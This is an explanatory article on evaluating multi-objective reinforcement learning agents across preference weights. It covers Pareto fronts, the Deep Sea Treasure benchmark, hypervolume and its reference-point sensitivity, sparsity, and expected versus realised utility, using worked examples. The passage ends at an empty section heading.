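# Evaluating multi-objective reinforcement learning across the range of preferences

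## Background: several rewards, preference weights and ways of training

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes its total reward large. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent several rewards at each step, one for each objective. A truck might receive one reward for arriving quickly and another for saving energy. Driving faster usually raises the first and lowers the second, so the best way to drive depends on how much each objective matters.

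Multi-objective agents are hard to evaluate because preferences differ between users and change over time. An agent that suits a user who cares equally about time and energy may serve users with other preferences badly.

One response is to fix the weights in advance, add up the weighted rewards and train an ordinary agent on the sum. This is sometimes enough, but Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe cases where it isn't. In one, a public transport system trades commuters' time against pollution, and pays for the pollution with credits whose market price changes constantly. Nobody knows the weights at training time, and computing a new plan every day may be infeasible, so it makes sense to prepare a set of policies in advance so that, whatever the price, one of them will be best. In another case the weights never become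 explicit, because a committee has to decide or because one of the harms is hard to quantify, such as a spoiled view. People find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to put numbers on hypothetical ones.

Tuning a single reward by hand also has practical drawbacks. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* that an engineer who repeatedly adjusts the reward and watches the agent sees only a few of the possible trade-offs. Weights are also a poor guide to outcomes, since doubling the weight on a power plant's output need not double the output. Hayes and colleagues' example is two studies of controlling a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. Researchers in the first study got acceptable results with one combined reward, and those in the second found better policies by trying several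 ways of combining the objectives.

### The decision process and the Pareto front

The standard model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a probability distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. Only the reward function differs from the ordinary single-objective model: it returns a vector of d numbers, one per objective. A policy's return vector is the expected discounted sum of these reward vectors,

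V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where each r is itself a vector.

Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained an agent to drive a simulated 44-tonne truck along 3 km of highway, where electricity cost €0.50 per kilowatt-hour and a driver cost €50 per hour. The table shows average results over five trips for four of the driving styles the agent learned for an empty road. The names of the styles are not from the paper.

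| Driving style | Average speed | Energy cost | Driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 19.03 m/s | €1.63 | €2.20 |
| Medium | 21.15 m/s | €1.76 | €1.98 |
| Wasteful | 21.31 m/s | €1.93 | €1.96 |
| Fast | 23.03 m/s | €2.35 | €1.80 |

Costs enter as negative rewards, so the slow truck's return vector on these two objectives is (−1.63, −2.20).

Pareto dominance compares return vectors without weights. One vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. None of the four trucks dominates another. A fifth truck that cost €1.80 in energy and €2.10 for its driver would be worse than the medium truck on both objectives, and no user who dislikes both costs would want it. The Pareto front is the set of achievable return vectors that no other achievable vector dominates. Dominance rules out bad policies but does not rank the rest.

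### Preference weights and the coverage set

To rank those, a user has to supply preference weights: non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to 1. The set of all such weights is the preference space. With two objectives it is a line segment, since the second weight is whatever the first leaves over, and with three it is a triangle. Linear utility then turns a return vector into a single score, the weighted sum

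u = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_dV_d.

For the trucks, let w be the weight on energy and 1 − w the weight on the driver's time. The best truck is the one with the lowest weighted cost. Medium beats fast when

1.76w + 1.98(1 − w) < 2.35w + 1.80(1 − w),

which works out as w above 0.18/0.77, or about 0.23. The same calculation for slow against medium gives about 0.63. So the fast truck is best for users who put less than 0.23 on energy, the medium truck is best from there to 0.63, and the slow truck is best beyond that.

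The wasteful truck is never the best choice for any w. It beats the medium truck only when w is below about 0.11, where the fast truck is better than both. A user with linear utility can therefore discard it, even though nothing in the table dominates it. The remaining policies form a coverage set. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) define this in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* as a set that contains, for every weighting, at least one policy with the highest utility. Coverage sets are not unique, and smaller ones are preferable, but finding the smallest is far from trivial, according to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019). A user with a non-linear utility may need policies that a coverage set for linear utility leaves out.

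Whether policies may randomise explains most of the apparent disagreement over how much of the front linear weights can reach. According to de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, linear weights cannot select solutions where the front has a dent. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, cite a result that linear weights can reach any point on the front. Randomising fills in the dents, because an operator who tosses a coin before each trip to choose between driving fast and medium gets average costs on the straight line between the costs of those two trucks.

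Linear weights do not give precise control over behaviour, however. A mixture of fast and medium is optimal only at the one weighting where the two tie, and every other mixture of them is equally good there. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, note that methods built on linear weights therefore tend to concentrate on the extreme solutions, and that the best behaviour can jump as the weights change. An agent whose behaviour changes abruptly at some weighting may thus be acting optimally under linear utility.

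### Three kinds of trained agent

The oldest approach trains one policy for one set of weights. The designer picks the weights, then uses any single-objective algorithm to train the policy on the weighted sum of the rewards. If the preference changes, the designer has to retrain the policy.

A second approach produces a policy set, which is several separately stored policies from which someone chooses once the preference is known. The simplest method is to go through a series of weightings, training and storing a policy for each. Hayes and colleagues note that this can miss policies if the steps between weightings are large, and trains the same policy repeatedly if they are small.

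A better loop uses the stored policies to decide where to train next. The corner weights are the two ends of the range and the weightings at which the best stored policy changes, which are 0.23 and 0.63 in the truck example. The largest possible gain always lies at one of these corners. Between two neighbouring corners the same stored policy stays best, so the utility already achieved is a straight line. The best achievable utility is a maximum over many straight lines, so it can only bend upwards. The gap between the two is therefore greatest at one end of the interval. So an algorithm only needs to estimate the possible gain at each corner and train where the estimate is largest.

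Population methods build a policy set by keeping many policies at once, each suited to different preferences, and improving them over generations. In one method that Hayes and colleagues describe, a model fitted to earlier training results predicts which pairs of policy and weighting would improve the set most. The algorithm then trains each chosen policy under its paired weighting to produce the next generation.

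The third approach trains a preference-conditioned policy, a single network that takes the preference weights as input alongside the state. Training typically draws new weights for each episode, and the agent acts on them. A second network estimates the return on each objective separately, and the weights combine these estimates into a single number that determines the update. Afterwards, a user can enter any weights, including ones not used in training. Similar preferences often call for similar behaviour, so sharing one network avoids much relearning. Hayes and colleagues report that a single conditioned network did better than several separate ones when preferences changed in real time.

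Despite this convenience, a conditioned network has to learn the link between weights and behaviour. With a set of policies, a few multiplications pick the right one, provided the estimates of the policies' returns are good. A conditioned network may be able to drive in an excellent energy-saving way but fail to do so when the user asks for energy saving. Kubo and colleagues remark that earlier single-network methods generally assume, without verifying it, that policies vary regularly with the weights. There is some evidence that this assumption can fail. When Chen and colleagues trained two strong conditioned methods on only a handful of weightings (each objective alone, plus the even split), both did notably worse over the full preference space than when trained on all of it.

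These approaches overlap. The truck agent is a conditioned network, but corner weights guide its training. Half of its episodes use the newly selected weighting and half use stored earlier ones, which helps the agent retain the trade-offs it has already learned. Terminology also varies. Hayes and colleagues use "single-policy" for algorithms that learn a policy for one known utility function, whereas *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) uses it for preference-conditioned methods, which are nearly the opposite.

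### Testing across the preference space

The basic procedure is to choose many weightings, at random or on an even grid, run the agent for some episodes with each, and record the return vectors. The details depend on the kind of agent.

A policy trained at one fixed weighting behaves the same whatever weights it is tested on, so the tester can run one batch of episodes and calculate the policy's utility at every weighting from the average return vector. For a policy set, the tester runs each stored policy and takes the highest utility available at each weighting. Because the averages are noisy, taking the maximum will favour policies that happened to have lucky episodes. A preference-conditioned policy takes the weighting as an input, so the tester has to run it afresh at each one. The record should keep each return vector together with the weights that produced it, because the vectors alone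 show what the agent can do but not whether its behaviour matches each user's preferences.

The number of weightings varies widely between experiments. Chen and colleagues compare algorithms at 500 randomly drawn weightings, with five random seeds for each. Pathare and colleagues use 500 equally spaced weightings with five episodes each, while de las Heras Molins and colleagues use 30 equally spaced weightings with a batch of parallel episodes for each. The last two experiments have three objectives, so their weightings form a triangular grid. The spacing on each weight is about a thirtieth with 500 points and roughly a sixth with 30, which is coarse enough to miss a narrow range of preferences where the agent misbehaves.

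A sweep of this kind can reveal unexpected behaviour. On the empty road, the truck agent's 500 weightings yielded 19 undominated, collision-free driving styles. In two of them, the truck drives at under 2 metres per second, covers less than 400 metres and runs out of time. Its energy cost is so low, €0.16 in one case, that no other style dominates it on energy and driver time. If the score included only those two costs, such a truck would even win at equal weights, with a weighted cost of about €1.48 against €1.87 for the medium truck. No choice of weights on the two costs could replace the agent's third objective, which guards against this behaviour with a €4.41 reward for reaching the destination and a €1,000 penalty for a collision.

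### Three invented agents

It is hard to check whether a performance measure behaves sensibly on real agents, because they are noisy and their true Pareto fronts are usually unknown. Three invented agents, each with two objectives and no randomness, make the check easy. Higher returns are better on both objectives.

The fixed agent returns (6,6) whatever the weights. It could be a policy trained once for a user with balanced preferences, or a conditioned network that ignores the weights. The matching agent returns (9,1) when the first weight is at least one half and (1,9) otherwise, so it favours whichever objective the user favours. The reversed agent has the same two behaviours but picks the wrong one each time. A conditioned network could learn to do this, but a policy set with a competent selection step could not produce it. None of the vectors (6,6), (9,1) and (1,9) dominates another.

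| Agent | Returns when first weight is ½ or more | Returns when first weight is below ½ | Utility at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | (6,6) | (6,6) | ½·6 + ½·6 = 6 |
| Matching | (9,1) | (1,9) | ½·9 + ½·1 = 5 |
| Reversed | (1,9) | (9,1) | ½·1 + ½·9 = 5 |

If a tester tries only equal weights, the fixed agent comes first with 6, and the other two tie at 5. This ranking is correct for a user who will always weigh the objectives equally, but it is nearly useless for judging the agents over the whole preference space. It ranks first the one agent that cannot respond to preferences, and it gives the same score to an agent that follows preferences and one that inverts them.

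To find out which agent has its choices backwards, the tester has to use unequal weights. Running more episodes at equal weights would not help, because utility is then half the sum of the two returns, and every vector whose entries add up to 10 scores 5. Looking at the return vectors would not help either. The tester would see (9,1) from one agent and (1,9) from the other, but a user with equal weights has no reason to call either a mistake.

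## Deep Sea Treasure: scoring a set of policies by hypervolume

Researchers had few common standards for comparing multi-objective agents until 2011, when Vamplew and colleagues proposed a test procedure and a suite of test problems. They sorted algorithms into two classes. Single-policy algorithms learn one policy per run, for one way of combining the objectives, while multi-policy algorithms learn a set of policies in one run. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) describes the procedure for single-policy algorithms. The tester runs the algorithm many times with different weights, pools the resulting policies and calculates the pool's hypervolume, a single number for how much of the space of possible returns the pool covers. The tester then compares this number with the hypervolume of the true Pareto front.

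A multi-policy algorithm needs no pooling because one run produces a set of policies. But the return vectors it stores are estimates, so Van Moffaert and Nowé run the policy behind each vector and score the actual returns.

All this requires knowing the true front, so Vamplew and colleagues chose test problems whose fronts they could work out. The best known is Deep Sea Treasure.

### Ten treasures

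A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid 10 squares wide and 11 deep, and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. Every step subtracts one point from the time objective. The treasure objective stays at zero until the submarine reaches a treasure, when the objective rises to that treasure's value and the episode ends. The environment is deterministic. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) proves that a route which bumps into something is always worse than the same route without the bump, and that running out of time is always worse than finding some treasure. The only routes left to compare are the shortest ones to each of the ten treasures. Richer treasures lie further away, so none of these ten routes dominates another.

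| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

With treasure as the first objective and no discounting, the return vectors run from (1, −1) to (124, −19).

### Why linear weights find only two of them

Put weight w on treasure and 1 − w on time. A solution with treasure t and n steps then has utility

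u = wt − (1 − w)n = w(t + n) − n.

None of the eight solutions between the nearest and the richest treasure is the best choice at any weight. The nearest and the richest tie when 2w − 1 = 143w − 19, which gives w = 18/141, or about 0.13. Both then have a utility of about −0.74. The next best solution is the treasure of 2, with −2.36, and the other seven are worse. As w rises, each solution gains utility at a rate of t + n, which is largest for the richest treasure, so the richest is best at every higher weight. As w falls, the nearest treasure loses the least utility, so it is best at every lower weight.

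The reason is that the front is concave, meaning that it lies below the straight line between its two ends. Suppose a captain goes for the nearest treasure on ten trips out of eighteen and for the richest on the other eight. The average trip takes 9 steps and brings back about 56, whereas the treasure 9 steps away is worth only 16. So if policies may randomise, mixtures of the two extremes dominate every solution between them. The middle solutions matter to users who need a deterministic policy, perhaps for safety or accountability, and whose utility isn't linear. For example, a captain who has to be back within 14 steps on every trip would want the treasure worth 50.

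Experiments confirm this. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé (2013), in *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simple learner at 11 evenly spaced weightings and repeated the experiment 50 times. It found only the treasures worth 1 and 124. Neural networks don't help, since the linear method tested in *gTLO* (2022) also converged to those two. More training or a finer grid of weights wouldn't help either, because the learner is already maximizing the weighted sum it was given.

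Reaching the middle requires a different selection rule, such as Chebyshev scalarisation. This measures how far a solution falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and picks the solution whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. In the 2013 experiment it found eight of the ten treasures. It is not guaranteed to find the best policy, because the learning rule relies on a trip's combined score being the sum of the scores of its steps, which is no longer true. Van Moffaert and Nowé's algorithm, Pareto Q-learning, does not combine the objectives. It keeps a set of undominated return vectors for each action, and it found all ten treasures.

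### Calculating hypervolume

To calculate hypervolume, the tester picks a reference point that is worse than every return vector on every objective. Each return vector and the reference point form opposite corners of a box, which is a rectangle when there are two objectives. The hypervolume is the total volume the boxes cover, counting any overlap once.

Take (0, −25) as the reference point, meaning no treasure after 25 steps. The first unit of treasure is available after one step, with 24 steps to spare, so it contributes a slice of area 1 × 24. The second unit takes three steps and contributes 1 × 22. Continuing up to the richest treasure gives

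1·24 + 1·22 + 1·20 + 2·18 + 3·17 + 8·16 + 8·12 + 26·11 + 24·8 + 50·6 = 1155,

which is also the maximum that *gTLO* gives for the problem. The two extremes alone score 1·24 + 123·6 = 762, or 66% of the maximum. Van Moffaert and colleagues report exactly 762 for their linear method. (The 2014 paper prints 768 for the same two solutions.)

The main argument for hypervolume is that set A is guaranteed a higher score than set B if, for every vector in B, A contains one that is at least as good on every objective, but not the other way round. This holds as long as all the vectors lie beyond the reference point. A developer who improves one trade-off without losing any other will therefore always see the hypervolume go up. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey, describes this property as still unique to measures based on hypervolume. Counting solutions doesn't have it, because ten poor trade-offs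 outnumber one excellent policy that dominates them all.

### Moving the reference point

The guarantee doesn't apply when neither set dominates the other, and the comparison then depends heavily on the reference point. Even when one set does dominate, changing the reference point can greatly change the size of its lead.

| Reference point | All ten solutions | Two extremes | Extremes' share |
|---|---|---|---|
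| (1, −19) | 393 | 0 | 0% |
| (0, −20) | 535 | 142 | 27% |
| (0, −25) | 1155 | 762 | 66% |
| (0, −50) | 4255 | 3862 | 91% |

The gap between the two sets is 393 in every row. Moving the reference point farther away adds the same area to both sets, because both contain the nearest and the richest treasure, so the gap becomes smaller relative to their hypervolumes. In the first row, the reference point is level with the worst value of each objective on the front, so the two extremes add no hypervolume.

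Changing the reference point can also reverse rankings. With the reference point at (0, −20), an agent that only ever fetches the treasure of 50 scores 50 × 6 = 300, and one that only ever fetches the treasure of 124 scores 124 × 1 = 124. With it at (0, −25), the first scores 550 and the second 744. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives a similar example with two larger sets, where one leads 44 to 40 under one reference point and trails 48 to 49 under another.

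Researchers have no agreed way of choosing the reference point. Van Moffaert and colleagues looked at the bounds of the rewards in each problem. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, took theirs from a discussion on GitHub. They reran the concave problem with linear weights, Chebyshev scalarisation and Pareto Q-learning, and all three converged to similar hypervolumes. This does not mean that the three methods covered the front equally well.

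Their reference point was (0, −50) and they discounted returns by 0.9 per step, which limits the time objective to a range of less than 8 points. Under those settings, the two extremes of the front alone reach about 97% of its hypervolume. Discounting also removes the treasure of 24 from the front, because it is worth 6.8 by the time the submarine reaches it, while the nearer treasure of 16 is worth 6.9.

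### Which solutions count for most

The area of a box is the product of its width and height, so a solution that barely beats the reference point on one objective adds little area, however good it is on the other. De las Heras Molins and colleagues describe this as a bias towards the inner regions of the front.

This can make hypervolume favor a set that is worse for some users. The five richest treasures score 1130 from (0, −25), or 98% of the maximum, although half the front is missing. The two extremes of the front score only 762, yet they are at least as good as the five for every user with linear utility, and strictly better for some. Both sets contain the treasure of 124, which is best for any weight on treasure above 0.13. Below that weight, the user wants the treasure one step away, and the quickest of the five takes nine steps. For a user who needs deterministic policies and has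 some other kind of utility, the five may well be the better set, so we can't tell from hypervolume alone which set suits a given group of users.

### Scale and the number of objectives

Changing the units of an objective doesn't affect the ranking, provided the reference point is converted too. Counting treasure in tenths, for example, multiplies every hypervolume by ten. But raw hypervolumes are of little use for comparing results across problems. The linear method that scored 762 on Deep Sea Treasure scored 15.7 million on a three-objective driving problem in the same paper. *PRISM* (2026) also argues that hypervolume values are hard to interpret because they have no direct link to utility.

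Some studies, such as *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) on humanoid robot control, rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1. This makes the numbers easier to read, but choosing which value counts as 0 also sets the reference point. Dividing by the hypervolume of a known front still leaves the score dependent on the reference point, which is why the shares in the table above range from 0% to 91%.

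With two objectives, a program can calculate the hypervolume exactly by sorting the solutions and adding up slices of area. The exact calculation gets much harder with more objectives. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) cites a proof that, unless P = NP, the running time of any exact algorithm must grow faster than every polynomial in the number of objectives.

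Hypervolume is usually estimated instead. *One Policy, Many Styles* draws 200,000 random points from the rescaled space and calculates the share that at least one of the agent's return vectors matches or beats on every objective. The standard error is at most about 0.001, which is fine for a few objectives. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Sung, 2025) includes a problem with sixteen. A policy that got halfway up the scale on all sixteen would dominate 1/65,536 of the space, so only about three of the 200,000 points would land there, too few for a reliable estimate.

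### Counting solutions and measuring gaps

Three other measures often appear next to hypervolume. Cardinality is the number of undominated return vectors in the set. Inverted generational distance is the average distance from each point on the true front to the nearest vector the agent found, so lower is better, and it requires a known front. Sparsity measures the gaps between solutions. For a set of N vectors, the tester sorts the values on each objective, squares the gaps between neighbouring values, adds them all up and divides by N − 1:

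sparsity = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ (gap)², summed over all gaps on all objectives.

Lower sparsity is supposed to mean a denser set with a finer choice of trade-offs. Park and Sung point out that even spacing gives the lowest sparsity when the endpoints and the number of solutions are fixed. Comparing sparsity can be misleading when either differs, as both do between the following sets of treasures.

| Treasures found | Hypervolume from (0, −25) | Cardinality | Sparsity | Inverted generational distance |
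|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1155 | 10 | 438 | 0 |
| Five richest | 1130 | 5 | 962 | 6.5 |
| 1 and 124 | 762 | 2 | 15,453 | 16.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 46 | 2 | 5 | 30.0 |

The set with only the two nearest treasures has the best sparsity. If the agent that produced it also found the treasure of 124, its sparsity would rise from 5 to about 7,570, even though the agent would be far more useful. Units matter here too, because sparsity adds the objectives together. Treasure accounts for 99% of the full front's sparsity and time for 1%.

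If a front collapses to a single solution, there are no gaps, so the sum and N − 1 are both zero and sparsity is undefined. Software that returns zero in this case would give the best possible sparsity to an agent that offers no choice. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, warn that a collapsed front can look good for this reason, and mark its sparsity as undefined. Definitions of sparsity also differ. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the distances without squaring them, which would give the pair of extremes a sparsity of 124 instead of 15,453.

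These measures can disagree on real results. In the 2013 experiment, Chebyshev scalarisation found eight treasures and had the lowest inverted generational distance, 0.034. A method that chose its actions by hypervolume found only five treasures and came second on distance, with 0.037, but had the higher hypervolume, 1040 against 959. Van Moffaert and colleagues attributed this to their method finding good solutions more reliably. They judged it the better method because they considered hypervolume the most important measure, though a user who wanted a quick trip might disagree.

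### Scoring the three invented agents

The invented agents show what all four measures leave out. The reference point for hypervolume is (0,0), and the last row assumes that (6,6), (9,1) and (1,9) are the whole true front.

| Measure | Fixed | Matching | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 36 | 17 | 17 |
| Cardinality | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sparsity | undefined, or 0 | 128 | 128 |
| Inverted generational distance | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

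The fixed agent's single box has an area of 6 × 6 = 36. The other two agents each have two boxes of area 9 that overlap in a square of area 1, so each agent's hypervolume is 9 + 9 − 1 = 17. The fixed agent, which ignores preferences, therefore gets more than twice the hypervolume of the matching agent, which follows them. But the matching agent gives higher utility than the fixed agent whenever either objective has a weight above 0.625, which is true in three quarters of the preference space.

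The matching agent scores better than the fixed one on cardinality and inverted generational distance, but none of the four measures in the table distinguishes it from the reversed agent. Yet a user who gives the first objective a weight of 0.8 gets 7.4 from the matching agent and 2.6 from the reversed one. The measures do not use the weights that produced each vector, which matters little for a policy set but a great deal for a preference-conditioned policy.

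### A small problem and its convex version

Deep Sea Treasure is also very easy. Cassimon and colleagues count 60 squares that the submarine can reach and four actions in each, so a table of about 240 entries is enough to solve it. They proposed a harder version in which the submarine accelerates and fuel is a third objective, with up to 355,740 combinations of state and action. A follow-up, *A Survey on Discrete Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2022), found that the original was still the most widely used. Eight of the 14 publications it tabulated had tested on the original, against three for the next most used benchmark. The original's small size is useful because difficulty exploring the sea is an unlikely explanation when a method misses the middle treasures.

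Researchers have also changed the treasure values. The default "Deep Sea Treasure" map in MO-Gymnasium, a standard library of test problems, has a convex front and a top treasure of 23.7 instead of 124. On a convex front, each extra step adds less treasure than the one before, so the middle solutions lie above the straight line between the ends and linear weights can select them. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) used these values, found eight of the ten solutions with linear weights, and predicted that a better choice of weights would find the other two. A linear method can therefore do well on "Deep Sea Treasure" in one paper and fail on it in another because the treasure values differ.

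Hypervolume is still the standard measure. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it as the main metric, and Bonin and colleagues pair it with expected utility, an average over users' preferences. Sparsity also remains in common use despite its faults. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hypervolume, expected utility and sparsity as the three standard metrics, and *PA2D-MORL* (2026) uses only hypervolume and sparsity.

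None of the four lists includes cardinality or inverted generational distance, although the toolkit documented in MORL-Baselines' *Performance indicators* has both. Distance to a known front can show differences that hypervolume misses. *SURFACE* (2026), a method for spreading solutions along a front in chosen proportions, improved a weighted form of inverted generational distance on Deep Sea Treasure and two other problems, while its hypervolume stayed about the same as the baseline's.

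## Expected utility and maximum utility loss: scoring by what users would get

Hypervolume can favour a set of policies that is worse for some users with linear utility and better for none, as the example of the five richest treasures showed. In *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015) argued that researchers should compare algorithms by the utility that users get from them. Often, a set with an optimal policy for every possible user cannot be found, so many algorithms only approximate one. Users care about how much utility they lose through the approximation. Zintgraf and colleagues complained that the usual measures did not express this loss directly, and proposed two that do, expected utility and maximum utility loss.

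### The two formulas

Let S be a set of return vectors, and let u_w(V) be the utility that a user with preference w gets from the return vector V. The expected utility of S is

EU(S) = E_w [ max over V in S of u_w(V) ],

where E_w is the average over users. The tester draws a user at random, gives that user the best vector in the set, records the utility and repeats.

Maximum utility loss compares S with a reference set R, ideally the true Pareto front:

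MUL(S, R) = max over w of [ max over V in R of u_w(V) − max over V in S of u_w(V) ].

This is the shortfall of the worst-served user.

Both measures need a family of utility functions, usually the linear one, in which w is the vector of preference weights. Expected utility also needs a probability distribution over preferences. Maximum utility loss needs the range of possible preferences but not their probabilities, and it also needs the reference set.

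Expected utility belongs to a class of scores for sets of policies that *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) defines as weighted integrals over single-objective versions of the problem. Adding a policy never lowers such a score, and the same policy adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. For example, with linear utility and uniform weights, adding (6,6) to a set containing only (9,1) raises expected utility from 5 to 6.56, but adding it to a set containing both (9,1) and (1,9) raises expected utility only from 7 to 7.125.

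### Best-in-set and realised utility

The formula for expected utility assumes that every user gets the best vector in the set. This is reasonable for a policy set with a good selection step, but a preference-conditioned policy does its own selecting and may get it wrong. Realised expected utility takes this into account:

EU_realised = E_w [ u_w(V(w)) ],

where V(w) is the return vector the agent produces when the user enters w. Replacing the best vector in S with V(w) gives a realised version of maximum utility loss too.

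The three invented agents show the difference. The table assumes linear utility, uniform weights and the reference set (9,1), (6,6), (1,9).

| Measure | Fixed | Matching | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-in-set expected utility | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Realised expected utility | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Maximum loss, best-in-set | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum loss, realised | 3 | 1 | 8 |

When the first weight w is at least one half, the matching agent's utility is 9w + (1 − w) = 1 + 8w, which averages 7 over that half of the range. The other half is a mirror image, with the same average. The reversed agent's utility is 9 − 8w when w is at least one half, which averages 3. Its worst case is when a user cares about only one objective and gets 1 instead of 9. The matching agent's worst case is at equal weights, where the user gets 5 instead of the 6 available from the reference set.

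The realised measures are the first to separate the matching agent from the reversed one. They also rank the fixed agent between the two, which seems right because ignoring preferences is better than inverting them.

Both the average and the maximum are worth reporting. Suppose the matching agent works as designed except when the first weight is above 0.95, where it picks the wrong behaviour. Its realised expected utility falls only from 7 to 6.62, still above the fixed agent's 6, but its maximum loss rises from 1 to 8, the same as the reversed agent's. But the maximum is harder to estimate. If a fault affects one preference in a thousand, a test at 500 random weightings will miss it about 61% of the time. Neither number measures the share of users who are badly served, which is closer to what Bonin and colleagues call abandoned preference mass.

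### Two definitions under one name

Current papers use "expected utility" for both quantities. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* defines it as the realised quantity, the average utility of the policy conditioned on each user's weights. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (Zhao, Che and colleagues, 2026) defines it as best-in-set. The function in the MORL-Baselines toolkit takes a list of return vectors and a list of weightings, but no record of which vector belongs to which weighting, so it can calculate only the best-in-set version. It would return 7 for the reversed agent.

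This matters most when a paper compares a policy set with a preference-conditioned policy, as both of these papers do. The realised definition doesn't apply to a policy set until someone specifies how to choose a policy for each user. If the tester takes the highest measured utility, the set's score assumes perfect selection and benefits from lucky episodes, while the conditioned policy's mistakes lower its score. Scoring both by best-in-set removes this imbalance but hides the conditioned policy's mistakes.

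The choice of definition probably didn't decide the winner in either paper. On a nine-objective building-control problem, the conditioned network in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* averaged 3,500, against 3,440 for C-MORL, a method that trains a policy set. Choosing the best policy in the set for each user could only have helped C-MORL. Zhao and colleagues compared their policy set with Envelope, a conditioned method, on a four-objective lunar landing task. Envelope averaged −28.4 and their own method 23.6, even though the best-in-set definition doesn't penalise a conditioned network for matching behaviours to the wrong users. If the results were closer, the definition could easily matter.

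A fairer test would measure realised utility for both kinds of agent. For a policy set, the tester can estimate each policy's returns from one batch of episodes, use those estimates to choose a policy for each weighting, and score the chosen policy on fresh episodes. For a conditioned policy, the tester runs the policy with each weighting as input.

Best-in-set utility is still worth calculating for a conditioned policy, because the gap between the two scores is the utility lost by giving users the wrong behaviours. The gap is 0 for the matching agent and 4 for the reversed one. A developer can sometimes recover this loss without retraining, by recording what the agent does at many weightings and making a lookup table of the weights each user should enter. A user of the reversed agent whose true first weight is 0.8 would enter 0.2 and get (9,1).

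An agent can get a high realised score without responding to preferences. On a simulated humanoid robot with two objectives, a conditioned method called PreCo had a sparsity of 0, which *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* interprets as collapse to a single policy. PreCo's expected utility was still 367, against 354 for C-MORL, which had found several trade-offs. One good behaviour can be worth more to users than a choice of worse ones. Similarly, an agent that always returned (7.5,7.5) would score higher than the matching agent.

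But collapse often lowers utility. The paper's own method includes a training term that pushes the network to act differently for different preferences. When the researchers removed it in a shorter training run on the humanoid, the front shrank to one point and expected utility fell from 511 to 383.

### Which users to average over

Uniform weights are a convenient default, but using them assumes that users' preferences are spread evenly across the whole range. If the users' first weights are instead spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the matching agent averages 5.4 and the fixed agent 6, so the ranking reverses. The two agents tie when the range is 0.25 to 0.75. A developer who knows that all users have fairly balanced preferences should therefore prefer the fixed agent.

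Even "random weights" can mean different things. One common method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each objective, then divides each by the total so that the weights sum to 1. With two objectives, this makes weightings near the middle four times as likely as those at the ends. The matching agent then scores 6.55 instead of 7.

The preference space is hard to cover when there are many objectives. Zhao and colleagues use evenly spaced weights, in steps of 0.01 for two objectives but 0.5 for six or nine. With nine objectives, this gives only 45 weightings, of which nine put all the weight on one objective and 36 split it equally between two. No user in this test cares about more than two objectives, so the score is weak evidence of how well a method serves users who want a compromise among all nine. A random sample of a few hundred weightings would also be sparse in nine dimensions,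 but it would include such users.

### Where the reference set comes from

Maximum utility loss is easiest to interpret when the reference set is the true front. On most problems nobody knows the true front, so researchers use the best solutions found so far. A loss of zero then means only that no tested algorithm did better for any user. If the fixed agent were the only one tested, its loss would be zero.

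A new result can also change the ranking of two existing agents. In the table above, the matching agent has a realised loss of 1 and the fixed agent has a realised loss of 3. Suppose a third agent achieves (8.5, 8.5). The matching agent now falls short by 3.5 at equal weights. The fixed agent's worst shortfall is still 3, for users who care about only one objective, so it now ranks ahead of the matching agent.

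Expected utility doesn't have this problem, because subtracting the reference set's expected utility from every agent's score lowers all the scores by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking.

### Two treasures or ten

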